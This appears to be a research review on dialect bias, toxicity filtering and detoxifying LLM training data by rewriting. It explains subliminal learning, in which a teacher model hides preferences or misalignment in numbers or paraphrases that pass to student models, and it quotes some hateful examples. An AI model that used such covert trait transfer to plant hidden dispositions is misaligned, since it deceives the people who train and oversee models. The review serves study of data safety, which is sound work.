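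In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate dialect and standard versions of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, the standard versions scored better on nearly every trait, mostly by small to moderate margins. The margins generally grew when a model saw both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek.

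In that side-by-side test, telling DeepSeek and the GPT-4 model which dialect each tweet was in widened the gap further. Kondapally and colleagues take this as evidence against the 2024 finding that overt prejudice had faded. But the two results are compatible, because the 2024 prompts named a racial group and the newer ones named a dialect. A model may have learned to speak well of African Americans but not of their English. The team also tried to remove the bias from Llama by training it to give both versions the same scores. On single tweets, the gap narrowed for half the traits and widened for several others, including intelligence.

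*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for scepticism. It tested how ten open models would judge a tenant, neighbour or roommate, using 260 messages in four varieties of English. The table gives the average q score for negative adjectives and the perplexity, which measures how badly the models predict text in each variety.

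| Variety | Score for negative adjectives | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | +0.154 | 243 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | +0.123 | 195 |
| Standard American English | 0 (baseline) | 71 |
| Nigerian Standard English | −0.167 | 46 |

A score of 0.154 means that a negative adjective is about 17% more probable. The scores were only modestly larger than those from a meaningless comparison between someone who likes red and someone who likes blue. For Nigerian Pidgin, "loud" and "quiet" both became more probable, which is not a coherent stereotype. The scores are also harsher for the varieties that the models predict worst, so part of the effect may be a reaction to unfamiliar text. The research on personas has the same rival explanation.

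But unfamiliarity doesn't explain everything. As neighbours, speakers of Nigerian Pidgin were described as "foreign" and speakers of African American English as "shady", a difference that a general bias against unusual text would not produce. Hofmann and colleagues had also tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that neither dialect in general nor deviation in general could explain their results.

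A deeper problem is that the paired tweets may not have the same content. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, read the instructions given to the crowd workers who wrote the translations. The workers had to correct punctuation, delete emoticons and spell out abbreviations, which made the tweets more formal as well as more standard. They were supposed to keep all swear words except one racial slur, but in more than 10% of pairs the original has more swearing than the translation. A model that judges the original more harshly may be reacting partly to the extra swearing.

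The three retests all draw on the same collection of pairs, so their agreement does not remove the doubt. Hofmann and colleagues partly address it, because they also tested eight features of the dialect one at a time, such as "finna" for "about to", and each evoked the stereotypes. Harvey and colleagues avoided the problem by using a program that applies a dialect's grammar rules to a sentence and changes nothing else. They asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, the resulting questions. Rufus gave the care instructions when asked "is this jacket machine washable?" but offered links to other jackets when asked "this here jacket machine washable?". Across the audit, it gave poorer answers to questions in several minority dialects. This is a failure of service rather than a judgement of character, but it is good evidence that form alone can change what a model does.

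### When a filter mistakes dialect for toxicity

Toxicity classifiers react to dialect too, and developers use them to decide which training text to delete or rewrite. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of this bias came from the people who had labelled the data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in that dialect. Abdullah and Orji cite later work in which detectors still rated the dialect as more toxic than standard English with the same meaning after the usual corrections for bias.

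Filters therefore remove harmless dialect text from training data more often than harmless standard text. Welbl and colleagues found that their filtering left models worse at handling the dialects of marginalised groups. If a developer sends flagged text to a rewriter instead of deleting it, the same error makes the rewriter edit some people's ordinary speech far more often than other people's.

Filters can make a similar mistake about subject matter. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited two word lists and two classifiers that developers use to filter pretraining text. The audit covered sentences that mention a gender or a place of origin, so it did not test dialect. A list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention people who are not transgender. Every sentence in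 this comparison had already set off at least one of the four filters, so the percentages show which filter reacts to which group, but not how often a mention of transgender people gets an ordinary web page removed.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. This figure probably exaggerates the filters' error rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. It also rests on the judgment of only two readers. But the sentences the students would have kept include a plain description of how a clinician examines a wart, which a toxicity classifier had flagged, and removing sentences like that removes useful medical knowledge.

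### What standardising removes besides toxicity

A rewriter that turns everything into neutral standard prose will lower most toxicity scores, but it can also change the content, as the translations that Harvey and colleagues examined show. In one tweet, the writer mocks men for being unable to bear pain and tells them to die slowly. The translator was told to keep the same intent in standard English, but wrote that men "are not the best at having a high pain tolerance" and replaced the hostility with a polite "What do you think?" A toxicity classifier would rate the translation as less toxic, and a developer might consider it a success, but the pair would mislead anyone who used it to study style alone, because the content changed too.

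Changing the register of a text may also change its sentiment, or at least a program may be unable to confirm that the sentiment is the same. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 tweets and their Standard English translations. Depending on the model, 15% to 53% of pairs got different labels (positive, negative or neutral) for the two versions. Some translations may have changed the meaning, and some models may have misread the dialect. Either way, a developer who uses such a model to check whether a rewrite kept the writer's attitude will get many wrong answers.

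Models used for rewriting may change nonstandard English to standard English without being told to. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room" as a continuation. A developer who asks such a model only to remove insults may find that it also standardises the English.

Standardising dialect removes the writer's voice from the text, along with evidence from which a model could learn who says what. If a rewriter standardises every dialect post that a classifier flags, the training data will contain fewer dialect speakers complaining about buses, chores and landlords like everybody else. The dialect text that remains will include parodies by outsiders, which Hofmann and colleagues suggest as one source of the stereotypes. Standardising could therefore worsen covert prejudice, although that is a guess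 until someone trains models on both versions and compares them. It may also change the model's own voice. Training on swearing produced a model that talks like a person who swears, so training on uniform, formal prose would presumably favour the persona of someone who writes that way.

None of this is necessary for removing toxicity. Take an invented example:

> I ain't doing no damn dishes for that fool.

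An editor who wants only to remove the rudeness can write "I ain't doing no dishes for him", while one who also standardises the language will write "I will not be washing his dishes". Both versions lose the swear word and the insult, and with them some of the anger, but the second also loses the dialect. A developer can't tell from a toxicity score which kind of edit a rewriter has made, but can find out by counting dialect features such as "ain't" and double negatives before and after rewriting.

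## Whether faithful paraphrases carry a trait

A paraphrase can carry a trait that no reader would find, whereas a reader can spot a deleted insult or a corrected "ain't" by comparing the two versions. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a language model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes and software updates. A second model trained on the paraphrases then named dolphins as its favourite animal more often.

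This is a case of subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training text that does not mention the trait. It matters for detoxification because developers usually rewrite text with a language model, which has traits of its own.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, using numbers instead of paraphrases. They gave one model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes every conversation) telling it to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of random-looking numbers, and a program discarded any reply that contained anything else. The team fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. Gisler and colleagues put the increase at 48 percentage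 points. Teachers with emergent misalignment also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the team had removed numbers with negative associations.

A system prompt can affect unrelated text because it slightly changes how likely the teacher is to write each token. Suppose a neutral paraphraser writes "big" rather than "large" 50% of the time, and a dolphin-loving one 52% of the time. Nobody could tell from one sentence which of them wrote it. Over 10,000 such choices, though, the dolphin-loving one would write "big" about 200 more times, which is four times the standard deviation expected from chance, √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50.

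Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the transfer to a few positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different tokens. When they excluded those positions from training, most of the transfer disappeared. This doesn't explain why learning to imitate a teacher's number choices would make a student model prefer owls.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the student and teacher had to start as copies of the same model. They also proved a result that helps explain why, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates it in a simple form.

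Let θ₀ be the parameters that teacher and student share at the start. Some training, perhaps to love owls, changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount t. Let f(θ) be the outputs that a model with parameters θ gives on the student's training prompts. The Jacobian J is the table of rates at which each of these outputs changes as each parameter changes, measured at θ₀. For a small t,

f(θ₀ + t) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jt

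The student trains to match the teacher's outputs, so its squared error is

L(θ) = ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + t)‖²

At the start, the gradient of this error is Jᵀ(f(θ₀) − f(θ₀ + t)), which is approximately −JᵀJt. Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient by a small step size η, so the student's first update is

u = ηJᵀJt

The inner product of the two changes shows whether they point in similar directions:

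t · u = ηtᵀJᵀJt = η‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never goes against the teacher's change. This holds whatever the training prompts are about. If the teacher's change was itself a small gradient step towards a stronger preference for owls, then to a first approximation the student's first step can't weaken the student's preference for them.

A model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates this. Suppose its preference for owls is a and its output on number prompts is 3a + b. Training raises the teacher's a by 1, which raises its number output by 3. With a step size of 0.1, the student's update to (a, b) is 0.1 × 3 × (3, 1), or (0.9, 0.3). The student's number output also rises by 3, and its preference for owls rises by 0.9, although it has trained only on numbers.

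A student built differently might have the number output −a + 3b. If it starts from the same output, its update is 0.1 × 3 × (−1, 3), or (−0.3, 0.9). It then matches the teacher's numbers just as well, but its preference for owls falls.

If the teacher's change makes no difference to the outputs that the student copies, Jt is zero and nothing passes on. Zhang and Chen tested this with small image classifiers. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then had a student copy only the teacher's outputs on handwritten digits. The student picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion in a small, simple network, but almost none in two convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition.

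The proof also covers only the student's first step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change. The owl experiment doesn't meet the proof's assumptions, because its teacher had a system prompt instead of new parameters and its student trained on sampled text.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, help connect the proof with the experiment. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity by roughly the same vector across number prompts. Fine-tuning a student on the teacher's numbers produces a closely aligned shift in its activity. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the system prompt, the numbers passed on almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift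 in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference.

Their account also predicts which traits fail to transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen2.5-7B (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the animal's vector directly to the original model did not change its preferences, and student models did not develop a preference for any of the four.

### The paraphrase experiment

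Gisler and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, 1,000 hostile to dolphins (one calls them vicious bullies) and 1,000 hostile to eagles. For each animal, they prompted one teacher to love it and think about it all the time, and gave a neutral teacher no system prompt. All the teachers received the same strict instruction to preserve each sentence's intent, including the line "You are a lens, not a filter".

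GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the team kept only those above 0.95. For the unrelated sentences, they also discarded paraphrases containing words that suggested the teacher's favorite animal, such as "ocean", "swim" and "fin" for dolphins. GPT-4o-mini accepted 84.8% of the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of unrelated sentences, but only 54.3% of its paraphrases of sentences hostile to dolphins. The neutral teacher's acceptance rate on the hostile sentences was also low, at 59.1%, so most of the drop was not due to the love of dolphins.

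Each student trained on 10,000 pairs of an original sentence and its paraphrase. It then answered each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often a student named the animal than a student of the neutral teacher did.

| Teacher's favourite animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
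| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

The dolphin and eagle gains are much too large to be due to chance, and they barely depend on whether the sentences attacked the animal. The other three gains are weak. The owl gain varied so much between questions that it could be due to chance, and the wolf gain (p = 0.026) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five animals.

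Blank and colleagues replicated the basic finding with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and stricter filtering. The model passed on a preference for tigers through paraphrases. Other researchers have reported that paraphrases can also transmit misalignment.

### Why the neutral teacher matters

Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 nano named dolphins 31.8% of the time. After training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of thousands of hostile sentences about dolphins, the student named them 34.4% of the time, a difference that could be chance. A student trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences named them about 52.5% of the time. Frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain this increase, since both students' training data had them.

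Both students had the same kind of source text, paraphrasing instruction, filters and training. The deliberate difference was the teacher's system prompt, so the extra 18.1 points most likely come from the prompt's effect on the wording. Without the neutral teacher for comparison, it would be unclear whether some of the gain came from Claude's choice of sentences or from fine-tuning on any paraphrases by GPT-4.1 nano.

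The neutral figures also show a weakness in the test with hostile sentences. Those sentences did not make the neutral teacher's student any less fond of dolphins, so the dolphin-loving teacher's influence had no measurable opposing effect to overcome. This is probably because each training pair contained an attack on dolphins and a rewording of it, which would teach a model to paraphrase rather than to dislike dolphins. Gisler and colleagues suggest that hostile content might block the transfer in a task that calls for opinions.

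Comparison with the neutral teacher can't rule out small differences in meaning between the two sets of paraphrases. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rejected 1% to 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. Among the dolphin-lover's accepted paraphrases of hostile sentences, the team found seven, or 0.3%, that softened or reversed the hostility. One changed a claim that ecosystems would benefit from spending dolphin budgets elsewhere into a claim that they would benefit from spending more on dolphins. At that rate, about 30 of the 10,000 training pairs would be flawed. These flawed pairs can't explain the main result, because the unrelated sentences, which don't mention dolphins, produced a similar gain.

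The paraphrases may also differ in tone. Gisler and colleagues list some paraphrases of unrelated sentences that only the second judge rejected. Four of the 16 by animal-loving teachers open with "Sure!" or "Certainly!", but none of the 17 by neutral teachers do. In the full set of paraphrases, the dolphin-lover used "your" 21 times and "enjoy" eight times, while the neutral teacher used "your" twice and "enjoy" once. These counts are among the most uneven in a large vocabulary, and a single sentence could account for one of them, since the training set has about ten paraphrases of each sentence. But the differences would also fit a slightly warmer writer. The team did not have human raters score the paraphrases.

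A student could not learn which animal to love from a warmer tone, although the tone might make it name a popular animal more often. To check this, one could test whether students of the eagle-loving teacher also name dolphins more often than students of the neutral teacher do.

### Traits that the rewriter adds

The love of dolphins came from the rewriter, since the original sentence about microscopes contained none. Rewriting can therefore add a disposition, which is a different problem from failing to remove one.

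The two problems can be hard to tell apart. A developer might have a model paraphrase abusive forum posts, train a second model on the result, and find that the second model is contemptuous of immigrants. The contempt may have survived in the posts' claims, as it does in "He's English, so count the spoons", or it may have come from the paraphrasing model. In the first case, the developer needs to correct or delete more of the content, while in the second, another round of paraphrasing by the same model could add more contempt. An experiment on detoxified training data therefore needs to control for the paraphrasing model as well as the text.

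*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that having another model paraphrase every example did not reliably remove a trait already in the data.

A rewriter might also pass on good habits. A model trained on rewritten abusive text could then behave well partly because a well-behaved model did the rewriting, and a developer might wrongly credit the milder style. This is speculation, because the paraphrase experiment tested only preferences for animals.

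These results only partly fit the view that models learn a kind of speaker. A reader who knows the history of bird names can guess from "Swallow-tailed Hawk" that the speaker lives in an earlier era, but no reader could guess from a paraphrase about microscopes that its writer loves dolphins. In Cloud's experiments, students that started from a different model did not pick up the trait either, so it seems to pass mainly to models that share the writer's parameters.

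### What exactly the student acquires

A student sometimes acquires a different trait from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favourite cities, animals and colours, and measured how much more probable each possible answer became in their students. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 508 of these, that answer was related to the favourite. For example, a teacher whose favourite was emerald raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss much of what the student acquired.

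Students may also fail to pick up the teacher's attitude. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from a teacher that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named cats in 42% of answers, students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, and the original model in 8%. When asked which animal they hated, two of the cat-hating teacher's three students almost never named cats, while the third did so in 60% of its answers.

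The pattern was different for the colour crimson. Students of a teacher that loved it chose it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. So a teacher sometimes passes on its liking for a subject, and sometimes mainly a preoccupation with it. Gisler and colleagues told their teachers both to love an animal and to think about it constantly, so asking students for their favourite can't show which of the two was passed on. A rewriter prejudiced against a group might likewise pass on the prejudice, or only a habit of mentioning the group.

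### The dispute over LoRA

Subliminal learning can be fragile. Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the student's prompts so they no longer matched the teacher's reduced transfer. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the system prompt could matter even more. They trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers about its favourite animal under the same prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. A preference that depends on one line of a prompt is barely a disposition, because a disposition should show in many situations.

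The paper's title refers to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and adds a small correction to each large grid of them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is the original grid, B is a grid with r columns, A is a grid with r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. The number r, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid has a million parameters, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 8 × (1,000 + 1,000), or 16,000.

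Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. When they trained all the parameters directly (full fine-tuning), transfer disappeared. They suggest that at some ranks the student matches the teacher's numbers by adopting the preference linked to them, although it could have learned the number patterns alone. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

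Later work challenges the claim that LoRA is the cause. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found no transfer under full fine-tuning with AdamW, a standard optimizer, at any of eight step sizes. But with plain gradient descent and a well-chosen step size, full fine-tuning passed on the trait, though more weakly than LoRA. The paper also cites other studies that found transfer under full fine-tuning, one with far more data and another with a teacher steered by a vector. Blank and colleagues had found no transfer with plain gradient descent and could not reproduce another team's success with it.

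Even when a student does not pick up a trait, the training text can still contain evidence of it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), the aim is to recover the teacher's system prompt from its numbers. If s* is the true prompt and s is a guess, the average error in predicting the teacher's text is

error(s) = constant + KL(P(· | s*) ‖ P(· | s))

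KL divergence measures the gap between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. So with enough data, no other prompt predicts the text better than the one that generated it. Searching every possible prompt is impossible, but in 18 of 20 attempts, an approximate search on data from Qwen2.5-7B found a prompt that named the right animal.

Hu and colleagues also recovered traits from datasets that had not changed their students' preferences, either by training only the parameters that represent individual tokens or by adding meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a dataset does not carry a trait, because another way of training on it might transfer it.

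The dispute can't be settled for the original paraphrase experiment because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains GPT-4.1 nano. For developers, the risk depends on how they use the rewritten text. A developer who has a model paraphrase data and then fine-tunes a copy of that model on the paraphrases comes close to reproducing the experiment's conditions. The one-step proof gives no reason to expect a trait to transfer when a developer pretrains a new model on the paraphrases, because pretraining starts from random parameters and adjusts all of them.

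## What models learn from rewritten training data

Detoxified text is useful as training data only if a model trained on it behaves better. Researchers have trained models on several kinds of rewrites, from milder wordings of the same claim to new answers. Of these, faithful paraphrases are the clearest test of whether toxicity is a style that can be removed.

### Milder wording for hateful claims

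Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote hate speech, aiming to keep its meaning, then trained models on the result. The original statements attacked people for their gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. The team used Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model with three billion parameters, to do the rewriting, and named the whole procedure HSPD. They instructed the model to produce content "that conforms to human values". This goes beyond paraphrase, because a hateful claim has to change to conform to human values.

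The rewriter chooses its words by contrastive decoding, a method that compares two models at every step. The other model is a small one that the team fine-tuned on the hateful statements, so it predicts well what a hateful writer would say next. At each step the program measures the distance δ between the two models' probability distributions and turns it into a strength between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

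The program then finds the tokens that the hateful model favours most, relative to the rewriter, and lowers their scores:

s′ = s − α|t|

Here, s is the rewriter's raw score for a token and t is the hateful model's. The other tokens keep their scores. The strength α also determines how many tokens the program suppresses, so the program intervenes more when the two models disagree more.

Suppose δ is 1, which makes α about 0.41. The rewriter scores "scum" at 5 and "people" at 4, and the hateful model scores "scum" at 6. If the program suppresses "scum" but not "people", the score for "scum" falls to 5 − 0.41 × 6, or 2.54. Before suppression, "scum" was 2.7 times as likely as "people", and now "people" is 4.3 times as likely as "scum".

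The last step is reranking. For each statement the program samples 18 rewrites at different degrees of randomness and keeps the one with the highest value of

½(1 − toxicity) + ½ similarity

Detoxify, an open-source classifier, provides the toxicity score, and similarity measures how close the rewrite is to the original. A rewrite with a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.89, higher than the 0.825 for one with a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.95.

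The team fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 640 of the rewritten texts. They then gave it statements from ToxiGen, the machine-written collection about minority groups, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. Their main measure, toxicity probability, is the chance that Detoxify scores at least one of the 25 above 0.5. It fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for the kinds of hate that the rewritten texts covered. For statements about disabled people, which they did not cover, it fell from 0.40 to 0.19. (The paper's abstract gives the starting point as 0.42, but that is the score of two rival methods.)

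Shao and colleagues also trained models on rewrites made with the instruction alone, without contrastive decoding. The table shows toxicity probability for the kinds of hate covered.

| Model | Original | Instruction alone | Full HSPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The instruction alone had almost no effect on GPT2-XL but accounted for most of the reduction on the three larger models. Shao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

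One comparison on GPT2-XL is good evidence for the removable-style view. With one rewrite per statement and no reranking, contrastive decoding lowered toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.26. The rewrites were about as similar to the originals as those produced without it, with average scores of 0.847 and 0.845 respectively. If that score captured everything a statement says, a change of wording alone would have nearly halved the model's toxicity probability.

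### What a lower toxicity score leaves out

The similarity score does not capture everything that the rewrites kept or changed. In one of the team's examples, a post uses a slur to say that Jews are in charge, and the rewrite, "the Jews have taken control", removes the slur but keeps the conspiracy theory. Another post says that foreigners infuriate the writer, and the rewrite reverses the stance by saying that they "just don't bother me". A wish to stab a family one by one becomes a wish to "intervene harshly". The training text therefore mixed preserved hostility, softened hostility and new content, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

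Detoxify is also used both to help choose the rewrites and to score the trained model, the same weakness as in Welbl and colleagues' filtering experiment. GPT2-XL's toxicity probability was 0.28 with three candidates per statement, all sampled at one setting, and 0.18 with 18 candidates at six settings. Some of that drop may come from hostility that Detoxify misses in both the rewrites and the model's output. This is more likely because the model was tested on ToxiGen, a dataset designed to contain polite hostility that classifiers miss.

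Some of the retrained LLaMA2-7B's outputs endorse harmful claims without using rude language. Given a statement that any woman who sleeps with a trans woman is gay and should admit it, the model added "that's how I see it" in one continuation.

A more basic problem is that the "original" models had no further training, so the comparison can't show how much toxicity would have fallen after fine-tuning on 640 harmless texts about an unrelated subject, such as gardening. UniDetox, one of the rival methods, fine-tunes a model on machine-generated non-toxic text instead of rewritten hate speech, and it lowered OPT-6.7B's toxicity probability from 0.79 to 0.26. Much of HSPD's gain on that model could therefore come from fine-tuning on any non-toxic text.

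The retrained models also wrote less varied text. In GPT2-XL's continuations, the number of different three-word sequences, relative to length, fell by about half. The share of continuations that were empty or no longer than ten tokens rose from 4.6% to 9.1%, which left fewer chances for toxic text to appear.

Shao and colleagues present HSPD as a way to remove toxicity before a model learns it, but all their models had already learned from raw web text before being trained on 640 polite texts. The experiment shows that a little rewritten text can change how such a model talks. Someone would have to pretrain a model only on rewritten text to find out whether it would lack the tendency to produce toxic text.

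### Pretraining on explained harm

Maini and colleagues pretrained models from scratch, but on recontextualized text rather than paraphrases. Two classifiers first scored each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The pipeline kept the higher score, so a harmful page got through only if both classifiers missed it. Llama-3.1-8B then rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 into a dozen formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The team instructed it to explain why the material is sensitive and to make every sentence safe to read in isolation. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became the refusal dialogues described earlier, and a model turned these dialogues into essays on ethics, which the team calls moral education.

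To find out which ingredient mattered, the team pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. Each model then received the same chatbot training, which included refusing harmful requests, and afterward every model refused nearly all of them. Differences appeared when the team fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken safety training. The table gives the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests a model complied with) after this fine-tuning. From the third row on, each mixture adds one ingredient to the mixture above it.

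| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the models slightly worse. Adding the rewritten pages to the filtered ones lowered the rate by 10.2 percentage points, the largest step in the table. Adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5 points and moral education by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues describe the gain from moral education as the largest. Because the team added each type of data in a fixed order, the last one may have had less left to improve.

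The paper's headline result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, also depends on a warning token that the team inserted throughout unsafe training text. When the model writes, a program considers several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to that token. This filtering steers the model away from text it has learned to recognise as unsafe, so its effect is not evidence about rewriting.

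The 10.2 points come from rewriting, but not necessarily from the change in style. In the lynching example, the original page is a plain catalogue entry with no abuse to soften, and the rewrite adds a parent's explanation of racism. Training on many such rewrites exposes a model to the claim that lynching was wrong, which may not appear anywhere in the filtered text. To isolate the effect of style, the team would have needed to train a model on faithful paraphrases of the same pages. They would also have had to account for the rewriter, Llama, whose own safety training could have influenced the wording.

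Sam and colleagues used the same data to test when to introduce the rewritten text. They began adding it, together with the refusals, at the start of pretraining, after 20% or after 60%. Until then, each model trained only on safe text. Under ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that started at 20% was the safest. But when the team used the warning token to steer the output, adding the rewritten text from the start of pretraining worked best.

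A model that starts earlier also reads more rewritten text, so timing and quantity changed together. But if only quantity mattered, the earliest start should have worked best every time, and it didn't. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it has a grasp of language and the world. Their results provide little evidence about rewriting alone, because it was always combined with refusals. They do suggest that the effect of a rewritten page can depend on what the model has read before it.

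### Corrected answers and reworded bad ones

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of style with content. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 items of bad medical advice, the polite kind that causes emergent misalignment, mixed with the same number of ordinary chat examples. Epifano applied one of several treatments to a random selection of the bad answers and left the rest of the mixture unchanged.

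To correct a bad answer, a small Gemini model wrote a medically accurate answer to the same question, with about the same length, format and tone. To paraphrase a bad answer, the same model reworded it but kept every claim, including the false ones. The table shows the average rate of misaligned answers to 56 questions unrelated to the training data, by how many of the bad answers Epifano corrected or paraphrased.

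| Treatment | 10% of bad answers | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Paraphrased | 29.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Deleted | 28.4% | 26.8% | 26.3% |
| Corrected | 24.8% | 19.5% | 14.1% |

Paraphrasing the answers did not help. With only three training runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the rate runs from a fall of 1.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. Correcting the same answers lowered the rate by 3.7 points, well outside that interval. At least one paraphrase made the advice worse by changing "often considered harmless" to "completely safe", but on average a judge rated the paraphrases about as bad as the originals.

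If the model had picked up Gemini's own good habits from its wording, Gemini's paraphrases should have helped too. Correct answers that GPT-4o wrote for the same questions worked about as well as Gemini's corrections, at 25.1%, so the benefit of correction did not depend on Gemini.

The weak effect of deletion is more surprising. Correction cannot work only by diluting the bad advice with more good text, because the corrected mixture contained a larger share of bad advice than the mixture with deletions, yet produced less misalignment. Deleting half the bad answers left 3,424 of them among 10,273 examples (33%) and produced a misalignment rate of 26.3%. Correcting a quarter left 5,137 among 13,698 (37.5%) and produced a rate of 19.5%.

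The persona view could explain this. In the earlier arithmetic, each dangerous answer multiplied the odds of a malicious persona, and a few dozen answers were enough to make it the more likely one. By that reasoning, deleting a thousand of several thousand answers should hardly matter. Correcting them should do more, because it replaces evidence for the malicious persona with evidence against it. This is an interpretation, but it fits another of Epifano's results. When he deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added correct answers to new medical questions, the rate fell to 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion alone and for correction.

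Results with answers on unrelated subjects hint that style or voice may matter too. Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added advice on home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With the original answers, written by people, the rate was 26.3%, which was not clearly better than with deletion alone. When Gemini rewrote those answers, the rate was 21.8%. But the rewrites may have been more accurate as well as more like an assistant's, and one of the three automatic judges did not find a clear difference. Telling Gemini to write as a careful, harm-avoiding assistant had no measurable further effect.

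Correction also beat deletion in other tests, by 5.1 points on Google's Gemma 4 12B and by 14.9 points on risky financial advice. Epifano also cites preliminary work by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda on a Gemini model. For two of three traits, dropping the prompts that seemed responsible for the trait had almost no effect, but replacing the answers to those prompts removed it.

Corrections also help a model that has already learned from bad advice. Epifano briefly trained the misaligned models on 1,712 further examples. Corrected medical answers reduced the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 2.4%, and correct answers to other medical questions worked equally well. Ordinary chat examples, which had no bearing on medicine, roughly halved the rate, to 14.9%. This is another reason for studies such as HSPD to include a control group of harmless text.

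### Rewriting poisoned data

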